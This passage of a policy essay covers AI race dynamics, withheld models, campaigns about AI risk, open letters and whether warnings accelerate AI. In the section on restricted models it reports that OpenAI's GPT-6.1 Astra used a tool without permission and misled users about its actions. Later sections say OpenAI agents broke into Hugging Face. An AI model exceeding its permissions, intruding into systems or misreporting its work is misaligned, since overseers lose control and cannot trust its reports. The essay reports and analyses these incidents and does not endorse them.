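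Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board at the time, praised the delay in a paper she wrote with colleagues at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The paper, *Decoding Intentions*, is about how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say. One way is a *costly signal*, a statement or action for which the sender will pay a price if it doesn't follow through. CSET describes four kinds:

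- A company ties its hands when it makes a public promise that would be embarrassing to break.
- It sinks costs when it pays from the start, for example by building expensive testing facilities.
- It accepts instalment costs when it will have to keep paying in future.
- It accepts reducible costs when it pays up front but may recover the money later, for example by investing in models that are easier to understand.

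Toner and her co-authors counted Claude's delay as an instalment cost, because Anthropic gave up future revenue. They thought the delay showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have caused. Toner later said the comparison enraged Altman and that he tried to push her off the board, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment.

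Anthropic's delay was a weak way to slow the race in 2022, because restraint can't reassure a rival that doesn't know about it. The company gave its account in *Core views on AI safety* more than three months after ChatGPT came out. The delay was more useful later, as evidence to regulators and recruits of how the company behaves when it has something to lose.

It may also have cost Anthropic less than Amodei feared. By August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* put Anthropic's annualised revenue, helped by its success with programmers, at more than $65 billion and OpenAI's at about $40 billion. Anthropic might have earned even more if it had released Claude first. Still, a developer can evidently miss the first launch without losing the market, which weakens a common excuse for hurrying.

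### Restricted and withheld models in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page account of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it didn't intend to release to the public. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic considered a general release irresponsible because the model was so good at cybersecurity. Instead, the company gave selected technology partners access through Project Glasswing, so that they could strengthen their defences before attackers had equally capable models.

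This was an attempt to warn the public about the danger while letting few people use or pay for the model. It was better designed for that purpose than ChatGPT's launch. But rivals also learned from the warning what was possible, and a description of a frightening model can impress investors as much as a demonstration.

About two months after restricting Mythos, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with filters to catch dangerous requests. Its price was around half that of Mythos, according to *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*, an issue of DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. Anthropic also limited how much Fable would help people build frontier AI, citing concerns about accelerated development. Critics suspected that it wanted to avoid helping its competitors, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government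 Restricts it*. Either motive would justify the same limit, so the limit is poor evidence of which one mattered. Anthropic originally planned not to tell users when it had passed a request for help building frontier AI to a weaker model.

Project Glasswing's partners had limited time to prepare. Less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI classed its Astra model as "Critical" for cybersecurity. The two companies use different tests, so the gap is only a rough measure of how quickly a rival caught up. Even a few months can help defenders repair known weaknesses, but that much time would achieve little on an unsolved problem in alignment.

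OpenAI withheld a model for a different reason. It cancelled the October 2026 launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests. According to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), Saachi Jain, who is responsible for OpenAI's safety systems, said that the model didn't stay within its limits and permissions reliably enough. It had tried to use a tool or service without proper permission, and it was more likely than its predecessor to mislead users about what it had done. OpenAI had designed it to work more independently and not give up at the first obstacle, so some of the danger came from these improvements.

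Cancelling a finished product is a sacrifice, but OpenAI still had plenty to sell. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, later that month. OpenAI may also train new models from the base of the one it withheld. The cancellation kept an unreliable agent away from customers but did little to delay later models. OpenAI's September pause in training its most capable models had a more direct effect on their timing.

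Google and Anthropic both kept releasing new models that autumn, filling the gap in the market left by OpenAI's pause. These launches don't show that either company sped up in response, because companies prepare models months in advance. But they don't suggest that OpenAI's restraint led others to hold back either. Anthropic did later delay its next model, but each company had its own reasons, including Anthropic's fear of theft and the security failure that led to OpenAI's pause.

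Withholding a model also achieves less than it did in 2022 if the developer keeps using it. Claude's first version could do little to help Anthropic build the second, but a model in 2026 can write code and run experiments for its successor. A company may therefore give up the revenue from a launch and still keep much of the acceleration. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model this way is short, but it matters for this reason. The public sees only the weaker models that companies sell and may underestimate the ones they keep for internal use, as it underestimated language models before ChatGPT. Publishing the test results, as Anthropic did with Mythos, can correct this, but only if people believe a model is dangerous without being able to try it themselves.

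## Public campaigns about AI risk and what they change

Most people will never test a dangerous AI model, so a campaign about AI risk depends on them trusting someone else's account of one. For the campaign to reduce the risk, people have to hear the warning, believe it and care enough to press governments or companies. Those governments or companies then have to change a rule or practice in a way that makes catastrophe less likely.

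A campaign can lose nearly all its effect at any of these steps. A video that convinces a million viewers probably changes no law if none of them raises the subject with a legislator. But some campaigns skip steps, as when an open letter from AI researchers reaches a senator without most voters hearing of it.

A campaign can be worthwhile even if it probably won't work. If existential risk is 20% and an agreement would halve it, a campaign that makes the agreement 0.1 percentage points more likely prevents 800,000 expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. Nobody could detect such a small effect by watching what governments do, so researchers have mostly studied the steps from campaign to agreement separately.

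### How many people think of AI as a threat to humanity

Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, which works on public awareness of these risks, has asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. The question doesn't mention AI, so it measures how many people think of AI unprompted. "Robots" or "computers" counts as naming AI, but "technology" doesn't. According to Otto, who published the results, 7% of participants named AI in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey.

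With 300 participants, the 24% figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The latest rise is too large to be due to sampling error alone, but the rise from 12% to 15% could easily be. That small rise is disappointing for campaigners, because the year between the two measurements included an international summit on AI safety and the statement on extinction risk that many leading AI scientists signed. The earlier rise, from 7% to 12%, came as ChatGPT spread, OpenAI released GPT-4 and campaigners published the pause letter, so nobody can say how much of it the letter caused.

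Otto calls the method rough, says that some participants clearly don't take the questions seriously, and puts little weight on the 24% by itself. The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies, and may come across AI more often than most people. The trend across surveys is more reliable than any single result, since the same bias probably affected every survey.

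### Whether warnings change beliefs

Researchers at the University of Amsterdam began surveying a panel of Dutch adults soon after ChatGPT came out. To study how news coverage affects opinion, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, combined the panel's answers with 2,056 Dutch news articles from January to October 2023. They used a language model to classify each sentence about ChatGPT as positive, neutral or negative. Then they estimated each person's exposure from how often they used each news outlet and what that outlet had published in the previous four weeks. After removing careless respondents, they had 1,212 people at the start of 2023 and 750 by the autumn.

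News coverage made people aware of ChatGPT. Among those who hadn't yet heard of it, people with high exposure had a predicted 54% chance of learning of it by the next survey, against 45% for people with low exposure. But exposure had no detectable effect on how large or how positive people expected ChatGPT's impact on society to be. During the months when the pause letter and the extinction statement came out, the panel came to expect a somewhat smaller and slightly more positive impact.

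This is weak evidence about campaigns in particular. The panel members answered questions about ChatGPT, and someone can think it harmless but still fear later systems. Dubèl and colleagues also knew what each outlet had published but not which articles the panel members had read, and that imprecision makes real effects harder to detect.

Experiments avoid that problem because the researchers decide who reads what. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, mostly American and some British. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines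 in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in content but not in style.

The existential headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A second measure in the third experiment, on a ten-point scale, also rose, but the increase was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. So a few headlines can shift people's answers a little soon after they read them. The Dutch results are a reason to doubt that the shift would survive a month of other news.

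### Do existential warnings crowd out present harms?

Many critics think that even successful campaigns about extinction do damage, because they draw limited attention away from people already suffering from biased algorithms, deepfakes and lost jobs. In a 2023 editorial, Nature's editors urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* is a response to that editorial.

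Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test this claim. Participants who had read about extinction generally didn't worry less about immediate harms than the control group did, which is evidence against the claim as it applies to individuals. In the first experiment, their ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm went up by 0.18 points. Participants also worried more about immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

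In one contrary result, from the second experiment, the existential headlines lowered ratings of the seriousness of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third experiment tested the same question with 4,800 people and found no such drop, so the earlier result was probably a fluke.

The experiments can't rule out that concern about one danger crowds out the other in institutions. A participant can rate both dangers highly, but a foundation can't spend the same dollar on both, and a parliamentary committee can hold only a limited number of hearings. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's finding is evidence against distraction among individuals, but leaves open the effect on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

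The evidence from 2023 is mixed, but most of it suggests that warnings about existential risk did not draw attention away from AI's present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. The Ford Foundation's grants to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, rose from about $114,000 a year under a 2021 award to about $443,000 a year under an August 2023 award. But three of the four sessions on risks at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November were about subjects related to existential risk. The organisers argued that other international bodies were already handling present harms. These cases all come from the first few months after the warnings, which is too soon to see a gradual shift in funding.

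Critics also have to show that the warnings caused whatever distraction there was. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for the excitement and investment that critics blame on talk of extinction: ChatGPT attracted investment, and the faster development then made people worry about extinction. The paper concedes that a warning could distract if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that don't exist yet and plays down current harms. Campaigners can avoid such warnings fairly easily, and in the summer of 2026 they had current events to talk about.

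### From belief to action

Far more people think AI could end humanity than treat it as a political priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

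That leaves about 2% of voters who both expect extinction and put AI near the top of their list. Going by these rounded figures, about 7% of those who think extinction likely rank AI as a top issue, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Believing in the danger seems to make hardly any difference to how much people prioritise it. A campaign that persuades more people of the danger may add very little political pressure unless it also changes what they do about it. Some of these voters may not really believe what they told the pollster, since someone who expected extinction would presumably rank it above issues such as petrol prices.

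Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for messages that would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last overall. Existential risk had its best result among 18- to 24-year-olds, who ranked it fourth of the six themes.

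Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage more readily with things they can relate to their own lives. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, seems to be a counterexample because it had a large effect on public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that many of its viewers had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War, so the danger didn't seem abstract to them.

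Internet search data fit this account. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after both famous statements of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot.

The test has important limits. It ranks messages against one another, so existential risk could come last and still persuade some people. It measures what people find compelling, not whether they sign anything or call anyone. In focus groups, people cared deeply about the threat to jobs but rarely connected it to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Most of the paper's authors work for organisations that run campaigns or advise on policy, and the lead author's employer, the Seismic Foundation, had already been promoting a similar approach. The fieldwork also took place nine months before AI agents broke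 into Hugging Face, and losing control of an AI system is a much less abstract idea now.

A campaign about jobs may also win only retraining schemes or a tax on automation, neither of which would stop a company from building a superintelligence it can't control. But local grievances sometimes lead to policies that could slow AI down. In *AI's Economic Reckoning* (July 2026), Guggenheim described the push for a moratorium on new data centres as going mainstream among Democrats in the House of Representatives. People oppose data centres for many reasons, including their effect on the environment, but a moratorium would limit computing power whatever its supporters' motives.

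The gap between attention and action also makes it hard to say what a campaign achieves per dollar. Campaigners can easily work out what they pay per video view or per minute watched, but those figures don't show how many viewers go on to act. For example, a campaign that spent $100,000 on short videos at 5 cents a viewer would reach two million people. If one in 100,000 of them contacted a legislator, that would make 20 contacts. A campaign that spent the same amount on long documentaries at $5 a viewer would reach only 20,000 people. But if one in 200 of them contacted a legislator, that would make 100 contacts, five times as many as the first campaign, even though it paid a hundred times as much per viewer.

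### What the public wants

Most Americans already agree with campaigners that AI is advancing too quickly. In February 2026, 63% of American adults said so, while 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The share who thought it too fast was 71% in a May Economist/YouGov poll, reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and 64% in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in late September, after the break-ins. About eight in ten also thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

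*Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans hold this view. Only 23% of Americans trust Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trust Republicans more, and 39% trust neither. Voters worried about AI therefore have no obvious party to choose for now, and a party could gain by taking up the issue.

People want to slow AI down but not stop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September. Most were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China, and very few wanted development to stop completely. The United States can slow down and stay ahead of China only if China slows down too or the American lead is large enough to give some of it up.

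Poll questions about the speed of AI development can exaggerate support for any particular slowdown, because they leave out its downsides. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) notes that pollsters have rarely measured what people want from AI regulation against the tradeoffs. Polls by campaign groups need particular care. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the pause letter, found that most Americans wanted AI as capable as human experts either never built or built only once somebody had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. The second option is easy to accept because it assumes that such confirmation is possible.

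### Four open letters and what followed

Critics of AI development have put most of their public effort into open letters. Four have attracted wide attention.

| Date | What the signatories wanted | Who signed | Did they get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | A six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | More than 30,000 people | No |
| May 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI treated as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Leading AI scientists and chief executives | In part, for a time |
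| October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe, and public support | More than 50,000 people | No |
| July 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI research done by AI | More than 1,200 employees of AI companies | Not yet |

Several signatories of the pause letter considered it a success anyway. In Analytics India Magazine's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure*, Olle Häggström said that nobody had expected an immediate pause, and that the six months were meant to make the proposal concrete and start a discussion. Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, thought the letter had made it acceptable for politicians to discuss the harms of AI.

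They were judging their own work, but governments did start paying attention. By late 2023, existential risk from AI had been discussed at the White House and 10 Downing Street, and the President of the European Commission had spoken about it in the European Parliament. Biden's executive order came out at the end of October, and the British summit followed within days. Since searches for AI extinction and regulation hardly changed, the letters probably worked by persuading officials rather than rousing voters. The signatories' prestige may have mattered more than their number. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also impressed these officials, so the letters don't account for all of this attention. Some of the gains were lost when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

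The signatories of the October 2025 letter went much further and asked for a ban. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described them as a bipartisan coalition. The letter's 50,000 signatures show that a ban has committed supporters, but the United States did not adopt one. A year later, the White House reached an agreement with AI companies to manage the development of advanced AI, not prohibit it.

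"Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026, came from employees of AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for help building the tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort*.

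The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a count from the evening of publication, based on LinkedIn staff numbers. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Employees of xAI were notably absent. Many employees may not have seen the letter in time, and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, so the low percentages don't mean that everyone else disagreed.

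Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI also helped shape the letter's wording. The letter is unusual as a campaign because some of its targets helped write it. A company risks little by endorsing tools for a slowdown if it expects that nobody will use them. But the endorsement may matter later, because a company that has called the tools necessary will find it harder to oppose them once they exist.

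Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt, thought the letter was too soft. The letter opens by saying that AI could create a much better future but that this isn't guaranteed. Soares replied that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that people would immediately close a bridge if its engineers disagreed in this way. He also complained that "emerging risks" could mean anything from hacking to human extinction. Zvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and right, because a blunter letter would have had fewer and less important signatories.

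### Campaigns or break-ins?

The letter came out one week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so anyone who credits the letter with what governments did next has to separate its effect from the break-in's.

The order of events gives a little evidence about the letter's effect. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the pressure for government action back to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos on 7 April. On 4 June, Anthropic called for an internationally coordinated way to pause AI development. That month Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, apparently because of the cybersecurity risks. The letter can't have caused any of this. Altman, who didn't mention the letter, also said that the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally"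 and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

Politicians gave similar reasons. When Rep. Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey endorsed the letter on 4 August, he began with the break-ins and said they showed the need for mandatory rules (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). A month later, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called the incidents "a warning shot to us all" (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026).

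On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company agrees to have internal controls over its models, a team to check that they work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to make sure that problems get fixed. The controls are meant to cover biological and chemical threats and to prevent models from hacking or gaining unauthorised access.

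The accord's contents suggest that the break-ins mattered more than the letter. The accord deals directly with models that hack into other people's systems, but it contains nothing about pacing AI research, which was the letter's only request. It also has no formal enforcement mechanism (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026), though Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of several AI companies could have more force, because the commission can compel executives to testify. Baker Botts connects the investigation to the break-ins too.

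The talks between the United States and China are a closer match to the letter's request for international work. In September the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting AI incidents. But according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, official talks on AI had already resumed in May, two months before the letter.

Opinion polls don't show that the break-ins alarmed the wider public either. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was 63% in February and 64% in September. The comparison is rough because Pew let people say they weren't sure, and without those people its figure would have been 75%. People who already thought AI was moving too fast may have started to care more about it, which these polls wouldn't show. The poll that found only 6% ranking AI as a top issue came before the July incidents. According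 to Gallup (2026), Americans, especially young adults, had cooled towards AI in 2026 after two years of warming to it.

The incidents seem to have been the more immediate cause of what governments did, but their effect may have depended on earlier campaigns. Legislators who wanted to respond in August 2026 could draw on proposals that campaigners and researchers had been working on for years, and the public had some idea of what a rogue AI was. Suppose the chance of a strong law is 5% with neither a campaign nor an accident, 8% with only a campaign, 15% with only an accident and 30% with both. The campaign then adds 3 percentage points in a year without an accident and 15 in a year with one, so an observer who looked only at years without accidents would badly underestimate its effect.

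So far there is no strong federal AI law to credit to public campaigns. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a proposal that, according to a congressional aide, would force AI companies to take whatever steps an independent verifier considered necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. It would also block state laws on AI development for three years, which has divided potential supporters. Public worry and a dramatic accident weren't enough to settle that disagreement before the midterm elections.

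### When to ask for a pause

Some people who would support a pause later think asking for one early is a mistake. They argue that voters and companies may tolerate only a limited delay, so campaigners should save it for when researchers can use it best, with nearly dangerous systems to study and AI to help them. Zvi quotes someone who used to think slowing down was pointless because a year's pause at the time of GPT-2 would have changed nothing. This person changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents helped the best alignment researchers, and now thinks six extra months might decide the outcome. Early campaigners can also lose credibility if the models they warned about turn out to be harmless.

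The opposing argument is that political movements take years to build. The share of Americans who spontaneously name AI as an extinction risk took more than a year to rise from 7% to 15%, and longer still to reach 24%. Governments also need time to draft laws, and engineers need time to work out how one country could check whether another was secretly training a model. If AI starts to improve itself quickly, a movement that waits for clear proof of danger may leave only months for all this.

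People may also fail to recognise the right moment. Zvi, a careful observer, changed his view because of a single incident. Before the Hugging Face attack, he would have said that forcing AI companies to slow down was premature, though he wanted governments to prepare for it. After the attack, he thought OpenAI in particular might need to stop and fix severe problems with its models.

Whether a campaign for an immediate AI pause is a good idea can depend almost entirely on whether it makes people more or less willing to agree to a pause later. Suppose a six-month pause would cut existential risk by 0.5 percentage points if it happened now and by 2 points if it happened in a few years. Without an early campaign, the later pause has a 20% chance of happening. A campaign for an immediate pause has a 2% chance of success, so its direct effect is to lower the risk by 0.01 points. If the campaign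 also builds support and raises the chance of the later pause to 25%, it lowers the risk by a further 0.1 points. If it uses up goodwill and cuts that chance to 15%, it raises the risk by 0.1 points instead. In both cases, the indirect effect is ten times as large as the direct one.

The evidence on that is thin but slightly favours asking early. After the 2023 pause letter failed, governments still discussed existential risk that autumn, and more than 1,200 AI company employees still signed a letter about slowing down in 2026. Critics can answer that the 2026 letter got so many signatures because its organisers dropped the demand for a pause and avoided the word "pause". Failed demands may also have provoked opposition.

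People who wait to speak out in order to preserve their influence may also get into the habit of keeping quiet, and influence they never use does nothing to reduce the risk. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo says that until recently the alignment community rarely criticised AI companies. He recalls voting down a forum post years ago, probably because he was afraid that alignment researchers would alienate OpenAI, and he is now horrified by how sycophantic he was.

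Preparing for a pause without yet asking for one may avoid the choice. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, suggested this after the 2023 letter. He thought companies would never stop voluntarily, because their competitors would carry on, and that people should instead build a "pause button" for use if AI started to look much more dangerous. "Pacing the Frontier" makes a similar request. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed it, doesn't know whether or when a slowdown will be necessary but thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan. He would start with just the United States and China.

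Even this approach needs somebody to do the work soon. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, whose report on AI's risks and opportunities is due in 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the group commissioned studies of cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of AI models at its first meeting. The list doesn't mention tools for pacing AI development, though work on controlling models could include them.

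## How warnings about AI can speed its development

Anyone who hears that AI could become powerful enough to end humanity also learns that it could be immensely valuable to whoever controls it. Some people respond by campaigning for limits. Others have founded or funded AI companies, hoping to build it more safely, or decided that their country must get it first. Warnings can also provoke companies into fighting regulation, and developers train new models on text that includes the warnings.

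### Founders and investors who feared AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute now called MIRI, has warned about superintelligence since the 2000s. In March 2009 he spent four hours at San Francisco airport with Jaan Tallinn, who had made his fortune at Skype and had been sceptical about the danger. The meeting convinced Tallinn of the danger, and he became an early investor in DeepMind and joined its board, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023).

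Yudkowsky also hosted an annual AI conference that the investor Peter Thiel paid for. Demis Hassabis met Thiel there and secured his backing for DeepMind, according to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which alarmed people who didn't want Google to control the most powerful AI. The podcast episode *The Scouts* recounts a 2015 meeting that brought AI builders such as Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever together with people who worried about AI, including Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk. That February, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he emailed Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Musk, Altman, Sutskever and others announced OpenAI that December.

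Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, write that the developers who founded OpenAI and Anthropic feared what companies like Google and Meta would do with AI. They argue that market incentives then turned OpenAI and Anthropic into the kind of company their founders had feared.

In February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when few took AGI seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reprinted the tweet and read it as a retort to Yudkowsky's criticism. But Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel peace prize for this, because Altman thought AI would be safest if it came early and improved gradually.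 He was in a position to know why he helped start OpenAI, but he also had a motive to give a fierce critic some of the responsibility.

Warnings clearly recruited founders and investors, since several of them have said so. It is far less certain how much this sped up AI. Hassabis already wanted to build AGI when he met Thiel, and he might have found another investor within months. I have made up some numbers to illustrate how a single introduction could still matter more than a famous product. If there was a 30% chance that DeepMind would have failed without Thiel's early money, and a 50% chance that nobody would then have founded OpenAI, the meeting had a 15% chance of being necessary for OpenAI's founding. If AI would have been three years behind without OpenAI, the meeting brought it forward by more than five months on average, which is more than Oliver Habryka's highest estimate for the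 launch of ChatGPT.

### Tallinn's attempt to displace careless money

Tallinn has put more than $100 million into more than 100 startups. About half a dozen of the companies he has backed do fundamental AI research, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?* He told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care" and steer companies towards safety. When Dario Amodei left OpenAI, Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. He had mixed feelings about investing, because he liked the company's focus on safety but thought that adding another developer was "proliferation".

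By April 2023 he thought this plan had failed. Anthropic and the other AI developers he had funded hadn't signed a letter from an institute he had co-founded, which called for a six-month pause. He still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious developer he had seen, but wasn't sure that anyone should be building such models. He wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train them.

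Three years later, on the podcast Manifold, Tallinn described how little influence his investment gave him. He said he had played no direct part in Anthropic's decision to restrict its Mythos model. The company's board had grown, so each investor had less say, and the company now made decisions too fast for someone living in Estonia to follow. He had turned down a board seat at the start because he thought it would conflict with his other work on AI risk. He said he doesn't think he can make a company do something it doesn't want to do.

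The displacement argument works only if someone else would have provided the money. In that case, Tallinn's investment hardly sped the company up, and it gave him some influence, though by his own account not much. If no one else would have invested, he displaced no careless investor and helped create a competitor. A worried investor therefore does the least harm by investing in a company that could easily raise the money elsewhere, but the founders of such a company also have the least reason to listen.

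### If the worried people had stayed away

Defenders of these founders think that without them, somebody would still have scaled up language models a few years later, when chips were cheaper, and none of the leading companies would have cared about existential risk. One defender accepts that releasing GPT-3 sped up AI development without directly benefiting safety, but still thinks that the sooner it came out, the better.

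Richard Ngo's objection that the boom also paid for a great many chips applies to the hardware part of this argument. The part about caution is more convincing. A company whose leaders thought the danger was nonsense would have had little reason to study deception in its own models or to tell governments when one of those models became dangerous. If people had discovered the problem only after such a company had built very powerful AI, they would have had less time to prepare and fewer experts to ask.

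But the worried founders also hindered each other. Tallinn says that Hassabis once planned to build a comfortable lead, then stop and use the lead to make AI safer. The plan stopped working when OpenAI appeared, followed by Anthropic and xAI, because people and ideas move between the companies and keep any one from getting far ahead. The fear that motivated the first careful developer also motivated the rivals that ended its lead. On this account, it would have been best if Hassabis had heard the warnings and the next few founders hadn't. The plan was never tested, though, and Google might not have let DeepMind stop.

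### Has building the field done more harm than good?

People concerned about AI risk spend a lot of money recruiting more people like themselves through courses, fellowships, conferences and student groups, which they call field-building or capacity-building. Asya Bergal, who makes grants for this work at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), defends it in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

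Bergal's evidence includes a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, some of them at AI companies. Sixty percent named at least one programme or organisation that her team funded among the four most important influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group, and 11% named Yudkowsky's writing. Neel Nanda, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, told her that by default he would have gone into finance. His interest began at 14 with Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, and he nearly took a job at a trading firm before a year of internships led him to Anthropic.

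The survey shows that recruitment works, although respondents knew that a funder was asking and may have flattered it. It can't show that recruitment lowers the risk, because Bergal's team looked for people doing work it considered valuable. Someone who read the same warnings and went on to make models more powerful was less likely to be in the sample.

Her essay set off an argument in 2026. One critic said that, loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all came out of this recruitment, and that if they count, its effect so far has probably been strongly negative. Another participant found that plausible but not obvious, and argued that anyone who blames the movement for the three companies must also credit it for people with a long public record of taking the problem seriously, whom the world can now turn to for advice. A third doubted that society would have gained much useful time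 without the companies, and added that so much money now goes into AI for other reasons that new recruits can hardly speed it up further.

Bergal agrees that field-building can do harm, for instance by empowering people who make things worse, but thinks the benefits have probably been much larger. She says she bases this on her overall impression and doesn't try to prove it.

A made-up example shows why ordinary recruits aren't the main worry. Imagine 10,000 people working on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and a training programme that adds 500 to each group. Capabilities research grows by 5% and safety research by 50%. If lethal AI was five years away and progress depends only on the number of researchers, it now arrives about three months sooner, but safety researchers have done about 7,100 person-years of work by then instead of 5,000. The programme would reduce the total safety work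 done before lethal AI arrives only if it sent more than ten people into capabilities for every one it sent into safety.

A single founder may do more to speed up AI than all 500 of those recruits. The harm that critics blame on the movement comes from perhaps a dozen people, so counting where its graduates work won't settle the argument. One participant in the debate suggested judging programmes by incentives instead. Programmes that send people where they gain by building more powerful AI are probably bad, while those that pay people to help others understand the situation are probably good. By that test, a fellowship that places its graduates at frontier developers needs a better defence than one that trains journalists.

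### Do warnings advertise the product?

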